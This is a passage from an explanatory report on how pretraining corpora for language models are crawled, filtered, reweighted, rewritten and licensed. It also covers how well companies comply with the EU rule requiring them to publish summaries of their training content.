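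Bot managers leave more evidence. Common Crawl's failed fetches contain the refusals that Ansar and colleagues studied, but they do not show how sites responded to other crawlers. Sending a request under GPTBot's name is only a rough test, because a bot manager may also check where the request comes from and treat an imitation differently from the real crawler. When a site blocks a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the site's owner chose the block or kept a default setting.

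Site owners can see more than researchers here. The piano tuner's server log would show whether GPTBot requested the hammer guide and whether the server delivered it, but not whether OpenAI's filters kept the guide. The log also covers only one site, while a content delivery network handles requests to millions.

When a corpus is closed, outsiders can test the model trained on it. Waight and colleagues did this by asking commercial models to complete phrases from Chinese state media. A correct completion of a long, distinctive phrase is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data. A failure is only weak evidence that it was absent, since a model can be trained on a page without memorising it. These tests therefore cannot produce a list of what was left out.

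### What European law makes companies disclose

The EU requires companies to publish a summary of their training content, which is meant to make closed corpora a little more open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they have to report.

| Subject | What the summary must include | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
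| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion | The exact amount and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link where one exists | The size of each dataset |
| The company's own crawling | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains and all individual pages |
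| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else | Who licensed it |
| Filtering | General measures against illegal content and for respecting copyright opt-outs | Selection intended to make the model better |

The last row leaves out most of what an auditor of filters would want to know. The template specifically excludes "data selection practices" from its section on removing illegal content. A company that uses only part of a large public dataset is supposed to describe in general terms how it chose that part, but a sentence or two may be enough.

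The domain list has a larger gap because it covers only data collected by the company's own crawlers or on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there could comply without naming any websites. Even a company with its own crawler would rarely have to list the piano tuner's site, because sites with so little text would usually fall outside the top 10%.

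Nobody can calculate a retention ratio from a summary either, because companies report only the size of the processed data. The size bands are also very wide. Maynard, who collects the summaries, notes that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all fall into the top band.

The Commission deliberately left out these details to protect trade secrets about companies' data sources and curation. It also points out that the law requires a summary, not a technical description. Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling for approximate ranges.

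Some of the wording is also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reports that companies could not tell whether to calculate the top 10% of domains separately for text, images and other media or for all of them together. The choice matters because video sites can hold enormous amounts of data but very little text, so in a combined list ranked by file size they could displace many of the sites that supplied the text.

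Rights holders can ask a company whether it scraped a particular domain. The Commission recommends that companies answer but does not require it. The piano tuner could ask OpenAI or Anthropic about the hammer guide's site, but would have no right to a reply under the template.

### How companies have complied

Companies have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older ones. More than six months after the template appeared, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) noted that many major companies had released updated models but none had published a summary.

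Companies published summaries faster after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) had found 80 summaries by the beginning of December, about twice as many as in early August. It also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary and do not have one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. In August it found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

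Developers have published more summaries, but these have not added much detail. The AI Accountability Lab has graded 64 of them for transparency and gave only six an A or A+, all six from smaller European developers. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored higher than C+. The grades are the lab's own judgement, but its specific complaints are easy to check. For example, it notes that the summary for GPT-5.5 names Common Crawl as its only large public dataset and does not give the dates of the data.

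Some summaries are also hard to find or interpret. AIAL found several almost by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documentation. Google used one document for a whole family of models, although it had trained them differently. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so site owners could not tell which names to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used them for that model.

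*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares rules of this kind to nutrition labels and argues more broadly that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. For an audit, the most useful change would be for companies to name the Common Crawl snapshots they used, which is a small step.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that does not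 reply can receive a second request and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the disclosure rule itself is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

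## What developers can change

An audit can show a developer which stage of building the dataset reduced the share of text from a group of pages. Depending on the stage, the developer can then crawl differently, use the group's remaining pages more often, replace the filter or pay for text that its crawler cannot reach.

### Crawling by training value

A developer with its own crawler can rank pages by how useful they look as training text instead of by their links. Yu and colleagues designed Craw4LLM to do this. It works in a loop:

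1. Fetch a set of starting pages and collect the links on them.
2. Fetch every newly found page and score it with a quality classifier.
3. Put the scored pages in a queue, best first.
4. Move the top 10,000 pages into the corpus and collect their links.
5. Return to step 2 until the corpus has 20 million pages.

They tested the method by simulating crawls of 900 million English pages from ClueWeb22, the collection drawn from Bing's index. For comparison, they also simulated a crawler that favoured pages with many incoming links and one that chose pages at random. In some runs these two crawlers collected 40 million pages, and the classifier kept the 20 million it rated highest. They then trained a 411-million-parameter model on each selection. The table compares the models' average scores on 23 tasks with the score of a model trained on pages from the best-rated tenth of the whole collection.

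| Crawler | Pages collected | Score relative to the best-rated tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Craw4LLM | 20 million | 95.3% |
| Random | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Most incoming links | 40 million | 83.3% |
| Random | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Most incoming links | 20 million | 69.5% |

The team estimates that the link-based crawler would have to collect 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM, which needed only 21% as many. But Craw4LLM has to download a page before it can score it, so it also fetches many pages that it never uses. Counting those, it needed 48% as many pages, and this figure matters more to website owners.

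The method works because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages. On reading comprehension, however, a random crawl of 40 million pages led to a better model. The simulation also left out repeat visits and the pauses real crawlers make between requests, and it did not let sites refuse to be crawled.

Craw4LLM scores pages with DataComp-LM's classifier, whose training data includes Reddit answers. In an ordinary pipeline, a developer who stops trusting this classifier can filter the raw archive again. But Craw4LLM does not follow links from pages that stay low in the queue, so its archive would lack any pages reachable only through them. If the only link to the piano tuner's hammer guide is on a page of local classified advertisements, the crawler may never find the guide. Developers may also want to keep links as one signal, since the WebGraphMix experiments got their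 best results by combining a classifier with a site's position in the web graph.

### Seeds for under-represented languages

Developers who depend on Common Crawl cannot reorder its queue, but anyone can suggest seeds, the pages where it starts crawling. Since October 2024 the organisation has asked speakers of languages other than English for addresses of sites they know. Within a year, 67 people had supplied more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025).

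Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports gains from a similar campaign for African languages. The lab, at the University of Pretoria, helped 85 contributors in 19 countries choose 700 seeds in 34 languages. The next crawl held 343,000 more pages in African languages than the one before. The number of pages rose by 279% in Setswana and 160% in Luganda.

The lab credits the campaign for the growth, but a month-to-month increase does not prove that the seeds caused it. Comparing the 34 seeded languages with similar unseeded ones would be a better test. In a post about the same figures, abumafrim (2026), a research associate at the university, writes only that "we believe" such projects contribute. Swahili, a fairly large language, accounted for more than a quarter of the growth, with its pages increasing by about 91,000 (45%) to 294,000. African languages still made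 up only 0.057% of the crawl, and English had about 728 times as many pages.

Wrong language labels make the effect harder to measure. The Pretoria lab checked a shortlist of 892,000 pages from the larger crawl and, requiring two language identifiers to agree, could confirm only 109,062 as African-language text. Common Crawl's own identifier, CLD2, cannot recognise some of the languages for which Common Crawl collects seeds, so its statistics can't be used to tell whether the seeds for those languages worked.

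Choosing seeds carefully also takes a lot of labour. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes a set of domains donated by the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Ten native speakers each judged 3,000 domains by reading samples of 20 articles, which took about four months. Common Crawl kept 18,200 domains after removing those that were of poor quality or where it no longer found Arabic.

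The institute had taken its list from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives, so the seeds cannot lead the crawler directly to a site it never found, but they can bring it back to sites it has stopped visiting. Of the 19,001 domains that passed the quality checks, only 46% appeared in the three most recent crawls. Even when the crawler returns to a site, it takes only as many pages as the site's link rank allows.

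### Reweighting what is left

A developer can also leave the collection alone and change how often the model sees each part of it. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes selection, which decides which documents stay, from reweighting, which decides how much of each kind of text to sample. To undo the effect of refusals, the weight is the inverse of the share that remains:

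weight = 1 / (1 − share refused)

Suppose two equally large groups of news pages come from sites that refuse a crawler at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for neutral and right-leaning outlets, respectively.

| | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pages before refusals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share refused | 58% | 4.1% |
| Pages left | 42,000 | 95,900 |
| Share of what is left | 30% | 70% |
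| Weight | 2.38 | 1.04 |
| Pages after weighting | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |

Pollsters make the same correction when too few young people answer a survey. It works only if the people who answered resemble those who did not. This is doubtful for websites, because a newspaper with its own reporters has more reason to refuse crawlers than a site that reprints agency stories.

Suppose half of the neutral pages were original reporting and half were agency stories, and the refusals removed 45,000 pages of reporting and 13,000 agency stories. That leaves 42,000 pages, of which 5,000 are reporting and 37,000 are agency stories. Weighting each remaining page by 2.38 restores the size of the group, but original reporting makes up 12% of it instead of 50%. A developer who noticed could weight the reporting by 10, but the model would then train on the same 5,000 pages ten times.

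Repetition has drawbacks even at lower weights. If the developer planned four passes over the corpus, a model would train on each neutral page nine or ten times at a weight of 2.38. Later passes usually teach a model less than new text would, and they make it more likely to memorise the wording. The developer could instead cut the right-leaning group to 42,000 pages, which avoids the extra repetition but discards 39% of all available pages.

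*AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of further training for African languages, made both adjustments. Its developers gave each of the larger languages about 1.07 billion tokens. They used only a fifth of their 5.3 billion Afrikaans tokens, but used their 500 million Hausa tokens more than twice. Small languages have too little text for this to work. In the Pretoria lab's collection, 173 of 256 languages have fewer than a million tokens each, so matching the larger languages would take more than a thousand repeats.

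### Mixing by topic

Filters change the balance of subjects in a corpus, often without the developer intending it. Wettig, Lo and colleagues built WebOrganizer, described in *Organize the Web* (2025), to make this balance visible. It labels each page by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. They labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens and looked for better proportions with RegMix, a method that uses many small models to predict the best mixture, as the Olmo 3 team's search does.

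Wettig and colleagues also used the labels to find out why quality classifiers help. They copied the topic and format proportions that two classifiers produced, without using the classifiers to choose individual pages. The copied proportions gave better results than the corpus's original ones, but worse results than the classifiers. Part of a classifier's benefit therefore comes from favouring certain kinds of page, and a developer can choose the proportion of each kind openly.

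Topic labels also let a developer compare pages on the same topic. If the developer keeps the best 10% within each topic, rather than the best 10% of all pages, the tuner's hammer guide competes with other repair guides instead of university essays.

The developers of a model called Beam sorted pages by subject before filtering them, for a similar reason. They calculated that the usual rules, which are based on those DeepMind wrote for MassiveWeb, would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in science, code and mathematics. That was roughly 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in the final mixture, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They wrote separate filters for each subject instead.

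*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open Marin project sets the proportions of its training data. The team divides its text into 40 topics and five quality bands, which gives 200 groups, and has trained more than a thousand small models to decide how often to sample each group. Many small developers cannot train that many models. The method also optimises for benchmark results, so it will not restore a missing dialect or political viewpoint unless including it happens to raise a benchmark score.

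### Rewriting pages instead of dropping them

Some developers now have a language model rewrite pages that a filter would reject. *Recycling the Web* (2025) proposes this because human writing is growing slowly and filters discard much of what crawlers collect. NVIDIA rephrased low-quality pages for Nemotron-CC, an English corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which AI models wrote 1.9 trillion. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model that handles text and images, describes rejected pages as useful content beneath a "noisy or templated" surface.

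Rewriting can also make risky text usable. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo et al., 2025) proposes it for users' posts and other text outside the public web, which may contain private information. A rewriter can try to remove the private details and keep the rest of a document that a filter could only drop.

A rewriter might keep the dimensions in the tuner's guide and cut the shop advertisement around them, but it might also get a dimension wrong. If it turns a page in African American English into standard English, the corpus loses the dialect even though it keeps the facts. Rewording also makes audits harder, because a search for a distinctive sentence from the original will find nothing.

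Cost also limits rewriting, because a language model has to generate a new version of every page. Datology AI warns that good rewritten text is difficult to produce and can be "extremely costly". The company sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in making the work sound difficult, but also in persuading customers that rewriting is worthwhile.

### Generative curation

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the extraction software and the quality filter with a language model. The developer specifies in ordinary language what counts as useful training text. The model reads a page's raw code, follows the specification, and either produces clean text or discards the page.

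From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DataComp-LM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. The study compared the results by training models with up to 2.9 billion parameters and measuring how well they predicted text:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

A model that gives a 1,000-byte page a probability of 2^−800 scores 0.8 bits per byte, and lower scores are better. Models trained on the new text scored up to 12.9% lower than models trained on either of the other two corpora. A 12.9% reduction would bring a score of 0.8 down to about 0.7.

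Running a large model over billions of pages would cost too much, so the project trained three small models to imitate its decisions. Together they agreed with the large model 94.6% of the time on whether to keep or discard a page. Models trained on their output did better still, and the project used them to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. In a crawl of a billion pages, a 5.4% disagreement rate would affect 54 million pages. An auditor would need to check whether those pages are spread evenly across subjects and dialects.

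### Whose judgement the new filters apply

A written specification has an advantage over the word weights in an older classifier because people can read and argue about it. A developer could add a sentence asking for first-hand accounts of skilled trades, even if they are clumsily written, and run the filter again.

The language model still has to interpret the specification, and it learned from text that earlier filters had selected. Its judgement can be unreliable in hard cases. In the Arabic project, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about very good and very bad domains, but it rejected 28.9% of the domains they had rated medium and only 23.4% of those they had rated low. A developer could give the same specification to models from several companies and compare their retention ratios for different groups. Large differences would show that the choice of model matters as much as the written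 rules.

Developers can also combine borrowed classifiers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, describes scoring 7.75 billion documents with three such classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's and one trained on answers from Explain Like I'm Five. The developers used each document's highest score, so a page needed a good score from only one classifier. This reduces the influence of any single classifier, but pages of a kind that all three undervalue still get low scores.

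Every filter also needs a target, meaning the text or tasks on which the developer wants the model to do well. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that curation can improve a model's final performance only if the target differs from the uncurated training text. If the two match, the most curation can do is reach the same performance with less data. The paper suggests comparing a model's prediction errors on the target and on the uncurated text before spending money on a filter.

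Developers usually choose training data to raise benchmark scores, and the gains are large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public corpora and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. On ten tests, mostly multiple-choice, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. A change to a corpus can raise scores on all ten tests and still remove a dialect or viewpoint that none of them covers.

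### Paying for text

Changing a filter can't recover text from sites that refuse every crawler, but a developer can ask the owners for a licence, as OpenAI appears to have done with several large newspapers. At a hypothetical average of $100,000 a year each, licensing the 1,158 news publishers that Fan and colleagues excluded from their corpus would cost about $116 million a year, plus legal fees for each contract. The largest AI companies could pay that, but a university could not.

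Licensing news would bring little benefit to a developer that judges its models by test scores, since Fan and colleagues' models scored almost as well without text from news publishers. Medical text did improve their models, so a small developer that can afford only one licence would do better to approach a medical publisher. The tests did not cover political balance, which is one of the better reasons to pay for news.

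Open projects have a further problem, since a publisher that charges for its text is unlikely to let a buyer give it away. Marin buys no such text and instead uses 152 open datasets whose makers either allow broad reuse or explicitly permit training. Its raw collection still came to 25.25 trillion tokens. Much of that text comes from general web crawls, so the permission comes from the dataset's compiler and not necessarily from each page's owner. Marin downloads each dataset from its maker, so if the maker deletes a page after an opt-out request, later runs will not include it. Held accepts that this makes the corpus impossible to reproduce exactly.

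Libraries can supply text whose copyright has expired. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, which contain 242 billion tokens, equal to about 1.6% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The books need no licence, but most are too old to replace current journalism or medical writing. The collection also reflects earlier choices about which books Harvard's librarians bought and Google scanned.

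### Where curation belongs

Common Crawl's director and Baack disagree about who should choose which pages are used for training. The director told Baack in 2023 that anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by removing pages should do it "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

There is a good case for leaving Common Crawl's data unfiltered, even apart from its use to researchers who study hate speech. Developers can correct a bad filter only if the pages it discarded still exist somewhere. If Common Crawl filtered first, one small nonprofit would decide what to remove for all its users, often judging text its staff cannot read. Common Crawl says its team speaks "but a handful of languages".

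Baack replies, in effect, that the archive is already selective, because ranking by links makes pages from digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter it, and automating the ranking does not make it neutral. He suggests a more curated crawl with help from the public, and a formal way to request changes.

Baack also doubts that developers do the later filtering well. Most of the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl were by-products of training a model, and their makers did not update them when critics found faults. He would like dedicated intermediaries to filter Common Crawl continuously, explain their choices and respond to complaints. A developer could then choose between several maintained versions instead of reusing C4 and its unmaintained word list.

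The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the director objects to removing pages, while much of Baack's plan for the crawl is about adding them. Pages have to be added during crawling, but removals can usually wait until afterward, when they can still be reversed. Common Crawl's request for seeds, which began a few months after Baack's paper appeared, is close to the public involvement he proposed. For the Arabic list, Common Crawl went further and used quality ratings to choose where the crawler starts, though the crawler can still reach the rejected sites through links.

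There is still disagreement over who is responsible for harmful text once it is in Common Crawl's archive. Baack suggests that Common Crawl could change its terms of use to require developers to credit it, or even to disclose how they filtered its data. This would take little effort and would fill a gap in the training data summaries that European law requires, but Common Crawl would struggle to catch a company that ignored the terms and kept its corpus secret.

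Intermediaries would be more expensive. The Arabic project needed ten annotators and four months to rate one list of domains, and an intermediary would have to repeat this work in many languages as sites changed. Baack does not say who would pay for it. If AI companies paid, the intermediaries would depend on the developers whose filtering they were supposed to improve.
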